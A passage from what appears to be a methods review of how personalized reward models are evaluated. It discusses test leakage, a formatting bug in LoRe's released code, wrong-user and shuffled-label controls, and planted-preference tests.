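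Part of the difference is that simulated users are perfectly consistent by construction, as Dong and colleagues point out, so every comparison in the support set is reliable evidence. When Xu and colleagues reversed 20% of the labels for simulated PersonalLLM users, their method scored 84.7%, compared with 95.6% in their main experiment, although the two setups also differed in other ways. Real people's choices include some noise of this kind, and with only five or ten comparisons, a couple of careless answers can make the model learn the wrong preferences.

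Simulated preferences also tend to have the same mathematical form as the model that learns them. Barreto and colleagues' simulated users and PersonalLLM's both rate responses by adding up scores from shared functions with personal weights, and so do many of the models under test. A real person might want short answers about cooking and long ones about medicine, or dislike a response for a reason that none of the shared functions measures. The experimenter also decides how much simulated users disagree, whereas real annotators may agree about most of the pairs they see.

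In another experiment, Barreto and colleagues used existing reward models as simulated users, holding out one at a time, and the adapted model matched or beat the population model in most cases. They conjectured that the advantage would be larger with real users, because each of those reward models averages the tastes of many people, and individuals would differ more than the averages do. So far, the results from PRISM and Community Alignment don't support this. Simulations are still useful for checking that a method can adapt at all, but they are a poor guide to how much real new users will gain.

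### Who remains after filtering

Few-shot tests need users with enough comparisons for both a support set and a test set, so evaluators exclude users with too few. Eldagla and colleagues kept English-language Community Alignment users with at least 50 usable pairs and sampled 200 of them, who had a median of 225 pairs. Cai and colleagues dropped PRISM participants with fewer than six conversations. Xu and colleagues used the 38 Chatbot Arena users who had at least 25 training comparisons.

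The result then describes frequent raters, who may not resemble other users. Suppose 20% of a service's users have made at least 50 comparisons and gain three points from personalization, while the other 80% lose one point. An evaluation restricted to the first group would show a gain of three points, but the average over all users is a loss of 0.2 points. Frequent raters may also be more practiced and consistent, which makes their preferences easier to learn. But if they are hired labelers trained to a common standard, as on Reddit TL;DR, they may differ less from one another than ordinary users do, and the evaluation could understate the benefit of personalization.

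Shrinking the support set does not remove this problem. For Eldagla and colleagues' result at five comparisons, the model was given only five choices per person, from people who had each made at least 50. People who would stop after five might have weaker preferences or choose more carelessly.

A support-set curve can also mislead if the people change along it. If each point includes everyone with at least k comparisons, the right-hand end of the curve contains only the most active users, and a rise could reflect who those users are instead of what the model learned. Lee and colleagues' test of response selection has this ambiguity because it groups PRISM users by how many comparisons they had originally supplied. Evaluators can avoid the problem by keeping the same people and the same test comparisons at every k. They can also draw several random support sets per person so that the curve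 doesn't depend on which choices came first.

Evaluators can also check how much their filter matters by comparing the population model's accuracy on the people they excluded with its accuracy on those they kept. This is possible because the population model needs no support set. They can also include people with only six comparisons in the adaptation test, using three for the support set and three for testing. They would learn almost nothing about any one person this way, but averaging the results over several hundred such people gives a direct estimate of how personalization affects users who rarely give feedback.

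## How test information leaks into training

Splitting the data by user or by comparison doesn't guarantee that the test answers stay out of training. How much a leak distorts a claim about personalization depends on which models can use it. Suppose a leak gives away the answers to a fraction λ of the test comparisons, and a model predicts the rest with its honest accuracy A. Its measured accuracy is then

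λ + (1 − λ)A

If only the personalized model can use the leak, the measured gain is the true gain plus λ(1 − A_pers). If both models can use it, the measured gain is (1 − λ)(A_pers − A_pop), which is slightly smaller than the true gain. Suppose that without a leak the personalized model's accuracy is 62% and the other model's is 60%, so the true gain is 2 points. A 10% leak that only the personalized model can use raises the measured gain to 5.8 points. If both models can use the leak, their accuracies rise to 65.8% and 64%, and the measured gain falls to 1.8 points.

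If a personalized model and its baseline both trained on the leaked test data, a leak that helps them equally hides gains from personalization instead of creating them. But any leak looks like an improvement from personalization when the baseline is a downloaded reward model that never saw those data.

### Shared text and shared conversations

A person who picks the best of four responses supplies three comparisons with the same winner. If the evaluator splits comparisons at random, two of them may land in training and the third in the test. A model that has memorized the winning text will get the third one right even if it has learned nothing about the person's tastes. PersonalLLM has eight responses per prompt, so each response appears in seven pairs. If a coin flip sends each pair to training or test, a response in a test pair has a 1 in 64 chance of being absent from training.

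In PRISM, each participant judged responses to their own prompts, so the text alone identifies the choice and both models can exploit the leak. When many users judge the same responses, the population model can memorize only which response was most popular, while a personalized model can memorize each user's favorite, which produces a false gain from personalization.

Personalized models can have enough capacity to memorize their training comparisons. Eldagla and colleagues fitted LoRe, which gives each user a personal mix of shared reward functions, to the Community Alignment dataset. It predicted 99.5% of the training comparisons but only 61% of the test comparisons, while the downloaded reward model it was built on scored 64% on the test. Memorizing hurt LoRe because the evaluators had put all comparisons from the same turn in either the training set or the test set, but it would have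 helped if those comparisons had been split between the two.

The remedy is to keep all responses to a prompt on the same side of the train-test split. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) did this for PersonalLLM, with 9,402 prompts for training and 1,000 for testing. For Reddit TL;DR, it split each labeler's comparisons into two halves and did not mention grouping them by post, so summaries of the same post could have ended up in both.

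Splitting the data by prompt can still leak test information if the prompts are turns in one conversation. Someone drafting a cover letter may want short replies throughout, so a model trained on the second turn can do well on the third even if that preference lasts only a few minutes. The personalized model benefits most because it has parameters fitted to that person alone. Later prompts may also contain the earlier turns, including the response the person picked. If a later turn is in the training set and an earlier one is in the test set, the training text contains the response the person picked in the test example, and either model, personalized or not, could use it.

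Evaluators should therefore put each conversation entirely in either the training set or the test set. Eldagla and colleagues held out whole turns of Community Alignment, so other turns from the same conversation could still be in the training set. But this leak would have favored their personal parameters, which still didn't improve accuracy, so it can't explain their negative result.

### Other users' votes

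Suppose ten people judge the same pair of responses and seven prefer the first. If the evaluator tests on one person's vote and trains on the other nine, the training data show which response most people preferred. A model that predicts each person's vote from the majority of the others gets seven out of ten right, even if a model without those votes could do no better than chance. Holding out whole users doesn't prevent this leak, because other people's votes on the pair remain in the training data.

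The population model also learns the majority answer, so that part of the leak helps both models. A personalized model can also learn which users tend to agree with the tested person and use those users' votes on that pair to predict the person's choice. Recommender systems often work this way. This does use information about the user, but it doesn't show that the model can predict a choice between two responses that nobody has judged.

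An evaluation can use other people's votes on a test pair of responses if the service would have those votes when making the same prediction in deployment. A help site choosing which of five stored answers to show the next visitor may have thousands of earlier votes on those answers. A chatbot has no votes on a response it has just written, so to support a claim about the chatbot, the evaluator has to hold out every user's votes on the test pair. In both cases, the evaluator should exclude votes cast after the choice being tested. When earlier votes are allowed, the population model should receive them too.

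Xu and colleagues add responses judged by other people to the training data, so they had to guard against this kind of leak. To keep those people's votes out of training, they first remove the preference labels and user identities, and their model then labels the responses itself.

Test data can also enter through the base model, before anyone trains a reward model. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found that some base models, after answering one benchmark question, wrote out other questions from the same test set with their answers. One reproduced the next four programming problems in order, including a misspelling. These benchmarks were not preference datasets, but PRISM and Reddit TL;DR are also public and could leak the same way. Such a leak should help both the personalized and population models if they share a base model, but otherwise it can create a false gain from personalization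 or hide a real one.

### Profiles and settings

Many personalized models take a written profile of the user as input. If someone writes that profile from the user's full history, it can include the user's choices in the test. For example, a profile containing "rejected the long answer about visas" reveals the user's choice in a test comparison. The population model doesn't use the profile, so the leak's whole effect counts as a gain from personalization. If a model's accuracy would be 62% without the leak, revealing one test choice in 20 adds 1.9 points, which is more than the gains for new PRISM users described earlier. The evaluator should split the data first and write each profile only from the training comparisons or the support set.

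The same problem arises when a model reads a user's past items directly. Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) looked for it in *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, using an older LaMP task. The model sees up to six of a user's articles and predicts the category of another. One of the 1,605 test articles appeared word for word in its user's history. Removing the 9.7% of test articles most similar to those histories changed the advantage of a user's own history over a similar user's from 3.6 points to 3.7, so near-copies did not explain the advantage.

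Tuning can leak test answers even if no test text enters training. If developers choose the settings, such as the learning rate, that give the highest accuracy on the test users, they partly select for luck. Suppose 33 settings are equally good and chance moves each measured accuracy independently, with a standard deviation of one point. The highest-scoring one will look about two points better than it is. This bias favors the model with more settings tried, often the personalized one because it has more to tune.

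Eldagla and colleagues ran 33 such trials but chose the best one using separate validation data. Changing only the random starting weights moved validation accuracy by about three points, while neighboring settings differed by about a tenth of a point. They started every trial from the same weights because the search would otherwise have selected for lucky starting weights.

Choosing settings separately for each user on that user's test data is much worse. If two settings each predict 60% of a person's choices and their errors are independent, picking whichever scores higher on ten test comparisons gives an apparent accuracy of nearly 69% on average.

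Papers don't always make clear how their authors chose the settings. Xu and colleagues used different learning rates and other settings for different datasets, and they mention no validation set when describing the splits. They state that they used the Chatbot Arena test data only for evaluation. They also kept one configuration for all five runs and reported results from the last round of training instead of the best one. The choice of settings still matters, because on another dataset a learning rate of 0.3 scored 2.75 points lower than 0.01. They used 0.3 for Chatbot Arena, where their gain over the population model was just under three points.

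The remedy is to tune on data that are not used in the final test. For a claim about new users, the tuning data should come from a separate group of people. Both models should also get a similar amount of tuning.

### Simulated users and their responses

Simulations can leak test information through the way the experimenter writes the responses. Suppose one simulated user likes jokes and chooses between a joking reply and a plain one, while another likes bullet points and chooses between a bulleted reply and a plain one. A model that learns to score plain replies lower predicts every choice without knowing who is choosing. If each persona judges only responses written for it, a single scoring rule for everyone can identify the reply that fits the persona.

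The personalized model and the population model can both use this shortcut, so the personalized model's gain over the population model shrinks or disappears. Its accuracy will still look impressive on its own or next to an untrained reward model, and a reader may credit personalization for it.

Eldagla and colleagues avoided the problem by giving all 60 simulated users the same pool of responses. For each of 60 prompts, a language model wrote 20 responses, one for each end of ten scales of style or content. Every user judged pairs from this pool, and at least two users had opposite preferences on 37% of the distinct pairs. In one split of the data, directions fitted to individual users scored 91.1%, while a single direction fitted to everyone scored 52.2%, which shows that no general shortcut was available.

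With a shared pool, many comparisons contain the same responses, so the same text can again appear in both training and test data. To prevent this, Eldagla and colleagues held out whole prompts along with every response to them.

### The formatting fault in LoRe's code

LoRe uses an existing reward model to convert each prompt and response into a list of numbers, then learns from those numbers. Its released code stored each chosen response as a string and each rejected response as a Python list. As a result, chosen responses appeared in the chat template as ordinary text, while rejected ones included the list's brackets, quotation marks and commas.

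The same marks appeared in the training and test data, so a model could predict about 98% of held-out choices just by penalizing them. After Eldagla and colleagues corrected the formatting, accuracy fell to 59%, no better than the downloaded reward model's. They also discarded 151 of the 12,999 turns that had no rejected response. The original code had turned each missing response into a pair of empty brackets.

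The fault also erased the differences between users. All of LoRe's shared reward functions converged on the direction that separated bracketed text from prose, so any personal mix of them gave much the same result. A population model trained on the same files could learn to detect the brackets equally well, so the fault inflates both models' scores and almost eliminates any measured gain from personalization. But it creates a very large false gain over a reward model that hasn't trained on those files.

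Eldagla and colleagues corrected a second fault that was not a leak. The code extracted a column of numbers from an internal layer of the downloaded reward model instead of the model's scoring direction. The scoring direction serves as both LoRe's reference during training and the baseline, so using the wrong column can understate the baseline's performance and exaggerate any improvement over it.

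The 98% figure comes from running the released code, not from the LoRe paper. On PRISM, Bose and colleagues reported 71.0% for LoRe, 62.5% for the population model and 58.0% for the downloaded reward model. Eldagla and colleagues could not reach LoRe's published accuracies. They write that private correspondence with Bose and colleagues indicates that the preprocessing bug affected the published numbers. The April 2025 text of the LoRe paper contains no correction.

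It is unclear how the bug would have produced 71%. The population model in the same table should have been able to learn the brackets too, yet it scored 62.5%. The published experiments may have used a different version of the code. In any case, the 8.5-point gain on PRISM is not reliable evidence for personalization.

LoRe's results on Reddit TL;DR look sounder. Xu and colleagues ran the released LoRe method on their own stored representations from a newer base model. With 100 comparisons per seen user, accuracy was 65.3% for seen users (65.0% in the original paper) and 68.4% for unseen users (66.2% in the original). All four figures are far below the near-perfect accuracy that the brackets made possible.

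### Checks for leaks

The simplest check is to search the training data for exact matches with the test set. No test prompt, conversation or response should appear in training unless the claim being tested allows it. Searching for responses separately from prompts catches training responses that reappear under new prompts.

Near-duplicates need a measure of similarity. If e_i is the embedding of test item i and e_j that of training item j, the evaluator computes

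s_i = max_j cos(e_i, e_j)

and reads the pairs with the highest scores. *StepGuard* (2026), a study of safety filters for AI agents, applied this check to user instructions and tool descriptions. On every benchmark, at least 99.7% of the test instructions had a closest training instruction with a similarity below 0.90. The study also measured how close training items were to each other, which gives a baseline for what is normal in the data.

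Such a baseline is necessary because the same similarity score can mean different things in different embedding systems. In Romanova and colleagues' data, the histories of randomly paired users had an average similarity of 0.83, so a cutoff of 0.80 would have flagged most of those pairs.

Another check is to train crude predictors, such as one given only the lengths of the two responses, to test whether length reveals which one the user chose. On 66,540 held-out Community Alignment pairs, Eldagla and colleagues found that word count predicted 50.8% of choices and character count 49.6%, so length could not explain their model's accuracy. A length-only predictor that does better than chance doesn't prove a leak, because people may prefer longer or shorter answers.

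A predictor given only response length would probably have missed the LoRe fault, because a few brackets barely change the length. One given only the punctuation, or only the first and last characters, would have detected it. Evaluators should run such a test on the exact text the model receives, after applying all templates, because the raw responses did not contain the brackets.

A predictor that sees only the user's identity is a useful baseline when the task has a fixed set of answers. In the LaMP news task, always giving the most common category scored 47.6%, while giving each user's most frequent answer in the training data scored 67.5%. This was possible because all 323 test users also appeared in the training file. Using a known user's habits is legitimate, but a model could score 67.5% this way without reading the user's history.

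Evaluators can also randomize the labels. Eldagla and colleagues reversed each choice with probability one half and refitted their model. Its accuracy was 50.6% on PRISM and 49.8% on Community Alignment, both consistent with chance. An accuracy well above 50% would have meant the model could predict the test answers from something other than preferences.

This check can detect a leak introduced by formatting only if the evaluator reverses the labels before that step. If the evaluator reverses them in the raw data and reruns the whole pipeline, the LoRe code would put brackets around each newly rejected response, and accuracy would stay near 98%. If the evaluator reverses them after formatting, as Eldagla and colleagues apparently did by working from stored embeddings, the brackets no longer consistently mark the losing response, so the model can't learn the shortcut and the check gives 50%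 even on faulty data.

Reversing labels independently also fails to detect text shared between training and test, because comparisons that share a response no longer follow a consistent ranking. To detect it, the evaluator can rank the responses to each prompt at random and derive all the training and test labels from those rankings. The rankings are unrelated to the content of the responses, so a model tested on new prompts should score 50%. If it scores higher under the evaluator's actual split, it is recognizing responses from training.

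## Controls that separate personalization from general quality

Even with clean data, a personalized model may outperform its baseline for reasons other than its information about the user. It often also has more parameters and, unlike the baseline, has been trained on the dataset. Evaluators can separate these effects by testing a series of versions, each differing from the previous one in only one respect.

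### The ladder of comparisons

| Version tested | What it brings in |
|---|---|
| Off-the-shelf reward model | general response quality |
| Population model trained on the same comparisons | the dataset's prompts and its users' average taste |
| Personalized model with its user terms set to zero | a shared part trained alongside user terms |
| Personalized model given a random user's data | information about the wrong person |
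| Personalized model given a similar user's data | topics and tastes that similar people share |
| Personalized model given the user's own data | whatever is particular to this person |

The user terms are the parts of the model that depend on who the user is, such as personal weights or an embedding. If A is average per-user accuracy, the total improvement over the off-the-shelf model splits into three parts:

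A_own − A_base = (A_pop − A_base) + (A_zero − A_pop) + (A_own − A_zero)

The difference A_pop − A_base is the gain any model could get from learning on the pooled comparisons. In Cai and colleagues' PRISM results, it accounted for 4.9 of the 5.4 points by which the personalized model beat the off-the-shelf one.

The difference A_zero − A_pop compares two models that both treat all users alike. It can be positive because the user terms absorbed individual quirks during training and left the shared part cleaner, or because the personalized model was tuned better. Users benefit from this improvement, but a developer could deliver it without knowing anything about them.

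Only A_own − A_zero depends on the user terms. This difference can overstate the benefit of personalization, because the shared part was trained with user terms and may do badly without them. Evaluators therefore also need A_own − A_pop, the average per-user gain, which compares the personalized model with one trained without user terms.

### Why a penalty for the wrong user is not a gain

The wrong-user control gives a trained model another person's data in place of the user's own. If accuracy doesn't change, the model isn't using anything specific to the user. If accuracy falls, the drop combines two effects:

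A_own − A_random = (A_own − A_pop) + (A_pop − A_random)

A_own − A_pop measures the benefit of the right data, and A_pop − A_random measures the harm done by the wrong data. A service that would otherwise use a population model gains only A_own − A_pop.

The penalty from swapping in another person's data can exceed the gain from personalization, even for a perfect model. Suppose a share p of users, at least half, firmly prefer one response and the rest firmly prefer the other. The population model picks the majority's response and fails for 1 − p of users. A model given a random person's data fails when that person and the user prefer different responses, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). If p is 0.9, using the user's own data raises accuracy by 10 points over the population model, while swapping in a random person's data lowers it by 18. The penalty is 2p times the gain, so it can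 be nearly twice as large.

In the same example, replacing a user's data with data from someone in the same camp doesn't lower the score, although knowing the user's camp raises it by 10 points. Personalization can therefore be useful even when a user's own data and a similar user's data give nearly the same result. The small difference shows that the model has learned what kind of user this is but little else about them.

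Real models can have a large swap penalty and no gain. In *Is Personalized Modality Weighting Actually Personalized?*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied video recommenders that give each user their own weights for a video's images, sound and text. They compared six ways of setting these weights with a single set of weights for everyone. All versions kept a separate taste profile for each user, so the comparison tested only the weights.

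Zheng and colleagues tested a method that computed each user's weights from their taste profile. On one dataset, giving users other people's weights lowered the method's score by 4.6 points, but even with the correct weights it scored 0.7 points worse than a single set of weights shared by all users. When they computed the weights from a separate profile, the swap lowered the score by only 0.02 points. They conclude that the original loss came from the model's structure, because the wrong weights disrupted a path that carried much of the information about the user.

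Another method with separate profiles showed the opposite result. It beat the single set by 0.26 points on the same dataset, but swapping users' weights lowered its score by only 0.01 points, so its small gain had almost nothing to do with matching weights to users. A claim of personalization therefore needs both a gain over the population model and a drop in performance when the model uses another user's weights.

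### Shuffled labels and equal capacity

Another control is to retrain the personalized model after assigning each comparison to a random user, keeping the number of comparisons per user the same. The retrained model has as many parameters as the original and learns from the same choices, but its user labels no longer show who made each choice. If it matches the original's accuracy, the real user labels contributed nothing to that accuracy. If it does worse, the evaluator still has to compare the original with the population model, because fitting user terms to noise can make the retrained model less accurate than a model without user terms.

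The shuffle has to break up each person's comparisons, because if all of one user's comparisons are reassigned together to another user, the model learns the same tastes under a different label. Zheng and colleagues avoided this by swapping weights only after training, and only between users with similar levels of activity.

Replacing each user's history with one other user's can have little effect on accuracy. Romanova and colleagues trained their news-category model, described earlier, with each user's history replaced by that of one similar user, and kept the same replacements at test time. Accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 79.4% for models trained on users' own histories. It fell to 76.1% when they gave the retrained model the users' own histories at test time. The other person's articles may have identified the user to the model, although the experiment can't rule out that the model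 learned something from their content.

Evaluators can also use random groupings as a reference when examining a model's internals. *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (Sui, Malla and colleagues, 2026) trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, for each user. It looked for patterns that some users' adapters shared and measured how much of other users' adapters these patterns covered. Patterns from real users covered 14 to 21 percentage points more than patterns from random groupings of the same size. The user labels therefore carried real structure, though this alone doesn't show that the structure improves predictions.

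A control retrained with shuffled labels automatically has the same capacity as the personalized model. Researchers can also match capacity by giving the population model an equally large extra component that uses something other than the user's identity. Zheng and colleagues did this with a network that set the weights from each video's content. It scored 2.8 and 3.8 points below the single set of weights on two datasets and about the same on a third, so extra parameters did not help by themselves. But a control that performs badly is easy to beat, and they warn that its failure is not evidence for personalization. Tuning should also be matched. Ma and colleagues, for example, used the same optimization settings to train reward models with and without a summary of the user.

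Grouping users raises the same issue because it replaces one model with several. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) is a small example.

One study fitted a reward model to the choices of 21 workers, then fitted a separate model to each of two clusters of those workers. The pooled model correctly predicted 52.1% of choices, and the cluster models predicted 53.2% and 52.7%. An evaluator would need to compare the clusters with a random split of the workers into two groups before crediting the gain to the clustering. The evaluator would also need the pooled model's accuracy on each cluster, because the test sets may differ in difficulty.

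### Reward Basis Decomposition

Eldagla and colleagues call their method, which splits each user's weights into a population term w̄ and a personal deviation δ_u, Reward Basis Decomposition. A frozen reward model first turns each prompt and response into a list of 4,096 numbers, e(x, y). The method learns K directions in this space, which form the columns of a matrix V, and scores a response as

r_u(x, y) = e(x, y)ᵀ V w_u, with w_u = w̄ + δ_u

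Weights can be negative, so one user can reward a quality that another penalizes. Training fits all the terms together by minimizing the average log-loss over everyone's comparisons plus two penalties:

λ_pop ‖V w̄‖² + λ_δ (1/N) Σ_u ‖V δ_u‖²

N is the number of users. The penalty with λ_δ keeps each user's deviation small unless that user's comparisons justify a larger one.

On the Community Alignment users described earlier, the full model beat the off-the-shelf reward model by 3.0 points. Setting every δ_u to zero changed accuracy by 0.07 points, which is within the 0.19-point variation between runs. The population term therefore accounted for essentially all of the improvement. In a separate fit on PRISM, the population term alone scored 63.3%, compared with 59.0% for the off-the-shelf model.

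Eldagla and colleagues also scored each user's test comparisons with another user's weights. On both datasets, the results were about the same as with the user's own weights. This adds little to the previous result because the fitted deviations were so small that everyone's weights gave nearly the same scores.

The penalty does not seem to have suppressed real differences. Tuning had selected λ_δ = 10, the largest value in the original search, so Eldagla and colleagues refitted the model with nine values from 0 to 16. The user terms made no detectable difference at any of them. With no penalty, they contributed −0.12 points, with a variation of 0.24. They also produced no gain among the 141 users with at least 200 pairs or the 37 with at least 250. The test itself is unlikely to have hidden a contribution, because removing user terms after training tends to exaggerate their contribution.

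### Planted signals

A null result like this can mean that users hardly differ, but it can also mean that the model can't represent their differences, there is too little data, or the code is broken. Planting a known preference in the data helps distinguish these explanations. If the method can't find the planted preference, its failure to find differences in real data is only weak evidence that users hardly differ.

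On the synthetic users described earlier, a user's own weights scored 40 points higher than another user's, averaged over four runs. This comparison can miss real differences between users if the model can't represent them. LoRe's weights can't be negative and must add up to one, so with a single shared direction it gives every user the same model, and swapping weights changes nothing. LoRe scored 50.9% with one direction and 88.8% with two. Reward Basis Decomposition scored 89.0% with one direction because it could reverse that direction for some users.

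Synthetic users and responses may be easier to model than real ones, so the preference planted in PRISM, described earlier, is a useful second test. Eldagla and colleagues replaced the difference between each pair of responses along one direction in the 4,096-number space with an artificial one. Personal weights then predicted 87.7% of choices, up from 54.2%, while a single set of weights stayed at 57.3%.

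But the planted preference was very strong. It added a difference half as large as the typical total difference between two responses. Along a random direction in 4,096 dimensions, two responses typically differ by only 1/64 of their total difference, so the planted difference was about 32 times the natural one. Making the planted preference eight times stronger hardly changed test accuracy, which suggests that the method had already reached its limit. Finding the point at which detection fails would require weaker signals.

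Zheng and colleagues came closer to finding that point by planting preferences at four strengths. They measured how well each user's planted preference could be identified from the learned weights, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. From the weakest strength to the strongest, the score rose from 0.57 to 0.89 on one dataset and from 0.64 to 1.00 on another. A null result from a test calibrated this way is evidence against preferences strong enough for the test to detect, but weaker ones could still exist.

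Eldagla and colleagues likewise limit their null result to the representation, model class and data they used. They tested two real datasets and one underlying reward model. The result is good evidence that this kind of model gains nothing from user terms on these data, but weaker evidence that the users don't differ in predictable ways.

### Grading the wrong user on LaMP news

A random user's history differs from the target user's in topic as well as taste. Romanova and colleagues tried to separate the two by replacing the target user's history with others that resembled it more and more closely. They used the same LaMP news task and averaged the results over three training runs.

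| History given to the model | Accuracy | Advantage of the user's own history |
|---|---|---|
| User's own | 79.4% | |
| Composite matched on text and category | 78.4% | 0.9 points |
| Composite matched on text | 78.2% | 1.2 |
| None, in a model trained without history | 77.1% | 2.3 |
| Similar user's | 75.8% | 3.6 |
| None, hidden only at test time | 74.5% | 4.8 |
| Random user's | 69.2% | 10.1 |

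A composite is an artificial history of six articles from other people, chosen to collectively resemble the user's own. In the closest version, each article also has the same category as the one it replaces. The remaining advantage is 0.9 points, and one of the two intervals the researchers calculated includes zero.

A model given a random user's history scored 10.1 points lower than one given the user's own history. Most of that gap came from the harm done by the wrong history, since a model trained without any history beat the one with a random history by 7.9 points. The user's own history added only 2.3 points over the model trained without history. Comparing only against a random history would therefore have overstated the benefit of the user's own history more than fourfold.

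Topics explain much of the penalty. When Romanova and colleagues replaced the past articles with only their category labels, a user's own labels still scored 8.7 points higher than a random user's, or 86% of the full difference. Showing the history instead of hiding it added 9.7 points when the test article's category appeared among the user's six past articles, and subtracted 0.7 points when it didn't.

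The composite histories contained only other people's articles, but using them still beat training without history by more than a point, because the researchers had selected articles that matched the user's. A rough description of someone's topics therefore provided much of the benefit of personalization on this task, with little left for anything more individual. The study doesn't show that personalization was useless, because a user's usual topics are still information about the user.

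### Why hiding the history overstates the gain

Hiding the history only at test time lowered the score by 4.8 points, about twice the gain over a model trained without history. This overstated the history's value because the model had learned to rely on it and hadn't learned to work without it. A developer who didn't use history would deploy the model trained without it. That model learned to get more out of the article itself and scored 2.6 points higher than the model whose history was hidden.

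A small movie-tagging experiment by the same researchers gives a more extreme case. For users absent from training, the model scored 50.0% with their own history and 45.1% with the history hidden, an apparent gain of 4.9 points. But it scored 50.1% with a similar user's history and 49.6% with a random user's. The model apparently needed some history to work well, but whose history it was made little difference. The experiment was a single run and didn't include a model trained without histories, so it can't show whether providing any history improves on that baseline.

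The news results also depended on whether the model had trained on the users. Romanova and colleagues trained new models on half the users and tested them on both halves. A user's own history beat a similar user's by 3.2 points for seen users but by only 0.65 points for unseen users, with an interval from −1.1 to 2.2. A random history still lowered results for unseen users by 7.9 points. The model may have partly identified seen users from their histories and used what it had learned in training about their usual categories, while for unseen users it had to rely on information in the articles.

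### Replacing single records and scrambling profiles

Replacing a user's whole history can't show which past records matter. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) replaced records individually in *Less Is Personal*. Each record contains a situation and what the user did in it, such as an article and the headline the user wrote. The researchers matched each record with other people's records on task, situation, relevance to the current request, length and, where available, time. They didn't match on what the person did, because that is where personal preferences should appear.

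The outcome was how much a record raised the probability that a fixed language model gave to the user's actual output, compared with no profile. The user's own records raised the log-probability by 0.041 per token, or word piece, which made each token about 4.2% more probable. The gain was 0.024 (about 2.4%) for matched records from other users and 0.012 (about 1.2%) for random ones.

About 59% of the improvement therefore remained when the record came from a comparable stranger, since such a record can help as a worked example of the task. The other 41% is the better estimate of the benefit specific to the user. An index of output quality, set to 100 for the user's own records, fell only to 99.1 with matched records and 98.5 with random ones. These figures may overstate the benefit of an ordinary history, because Liu and colleagues trained their system to select records partly for being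 more useful than other people's.

Written profiles need similar controls. In *UXBench Pro*, Hong, Lei and colleagues (2026) described users of a Chinese AI assistant by seven characteristics, including age group, region, education and how often they liked or disliked responses. They tested a reward model on 800 pairs of responses from which real users had chosen one. An empty placebo profile changed the model's accuracy by only 0.1 points, whereas reversing all seven characteristics changed it by 7.3 points. The model was therefore responding to the profile's content, not just to the presence of extra text.

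Reversing a user's profile is a harsher test than substituting a random user's, because the reversed profile describes someone as different from the user as possible. But it doesn't show that the model interprets each characteristic correctly. Hong and colleagues ran a stricter test on technical proficiency alone and found no significant effect.

Hong and colleagues also used the reward model to compare answers that assistants had written with and without the user's profile. When the reward model wasn't given the profile, it chose the answer written without one in 62.5% of comparisons. When it was given the profile, that share fell to 54.8%. Scrambling the profile removed 57% of this 7.7-point shift. They take this as evidence that the match between user and profile caused the shift, but the remaining 43%, about 3.3 points, occurred even when the profile didn't describe the user. The share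 due to the match ranged from 66% for users who gave a lot of feedback to 34% for those who gave none.

### Studies that find gains

Other studies do find that models with user information outperform those trained without it. Sui and colleagues tested LINEUP on LaMP users who were not in the training data. LINEUP uses a person's history to choose from a bank of shared components, then fits eight numbers to that person. Compared with a model trained on the same task without user information, it raised accuracy from 47.0% to 64.5% on movie tagging and from 78.3% to 82.2% on news. In predicting product ratings, it cut the average error from 0.22 to 0.15 stars.

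One control suggests that much of the movie-tagging gain came from the user's history. Without the eight personal numbers, the method scored 63.4%. When a random subset of components replaced those chosen using the user's history, accuracy fell to 49.7%, close to that of the model without user information. A random subset may lower accuracy by itself, as a random user's data can, so this drop may exaggerate the benefit of the history, but the large gain over the task-trained model doesn't have that problem.

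The news result is harder to interpret. With only one past article per user, LINEUP scored 80.6%, a gain of 2.3 points, compared with 3.9 points with full histories. One article can reveal a topic but little else about a person, and some of the gain may come from improvements to the part of the model that all users share. Testing LINEUP with a random user's history and retraining it with no history would help separate these explanations.

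The profiles in *UXBench Pro* also raised the reward model's accuracy from 76.9% to 81.9% and improved 17 of 18 general-purpose language models used as judges. Those 18 models had no special training on the profiles, so a learned dependence on them is unlikely to explain the improvement. The reward model gained 14 points on pairs of responses that differed in how well they suited the user's preferred style, but nothing on pairs that differed in how well they recognized the user's current state or underlying need.

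User information can matter far more outside chatbots. *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders* (2026) reports how often a recommender's top ten included a product the shopper later chose. In a beauty-product dataset, this happened for 6.95% of users with personal rankings, compared with 1.30% when everyone got the same ranking. For sports products, the figures were 3.81% and 1.93%. A chatbot always has the prompt to work from, but a recommender without user information has no indication of what the shopper wants.

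Gains over population models are mostly smaller on real preference comparisons. They include the 0.7 and 1.4 points described earlier for new PRISM users and the nearly three points that Xu and colleagues found on Chatbot Arena. Participants in *PRISM-X* also only slightly preferred individual fine-tuning to pooled fine-tuning.

### Why the results differ

The model class is one likely reason, because Reward Basis Decomposition gives each user a single direction that applies to every prompt. In the adapters that Sui and colleagues examined, differences between one user's requests accounted for 83% of the variation in which shared patterns helped that user on movie tagging, and 61% on news. When they stopped LINEUP from adjusting its components to the request, movie-tagging accuracy fell from 63.4% to 58.5%. A model with one fixed direction per user would miss preferences that depend on the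 subject in this way.

The features may also lack the necessary information. Eldagla and colleagues used representations from a reward model trained on pooled preferences, whose training did nothing to preserve qualities that people disagree about. The population model in Barreto and colleagues' simulation had the same problem. The planted PRISM preference doesn't test for this, because the experimenters added it directly to the representation. A stricter test would plant the preference in the text and then run that text through the frozen model.

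The amount and kind of data per user also differ. PRISM has a handful of choices per person, and each records only which response the person preferred. A LaMP history contains the person's own past answers to the same type of question, such as the tags they gave to other films, so a model can learn the person's habits directly. The null result on Community Alignment is harder to attribute to a lack of data, because even users with at least 250 pairs showed no gain. The more informative next experiment on that dataset would keep the same users and comparisons but train the representation and let the user terms depend on the prompt.

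## How consistent people are with themselves, and the limit this sets

People who see the same two responses twice don't always pick the same one, so even a model that knew a user's tastes perfectly would not predict every choice. How often people make the same choice again limits the accuracy any model can reach. Without knowing that limit, nobody can tell whether 65% accuracy on PRISM is poor or close to the best possible.

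### From retest agreement to an accuracy ceiling

Suppose a user gives their usual answer to a particular comparison with probability p, which is at least one half. Retest agreement, a, is the probability that two independent answers match. They match if both are the usual answer or neither is:

a = p² + (1 − p)²

A model that has to name one response does best to name the usual choice, and it is then right with probability p. Since 2a − 1 = (2p − 1)², the best possible accuracy follows from the retest agreement:

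max(p, 1 − p) = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

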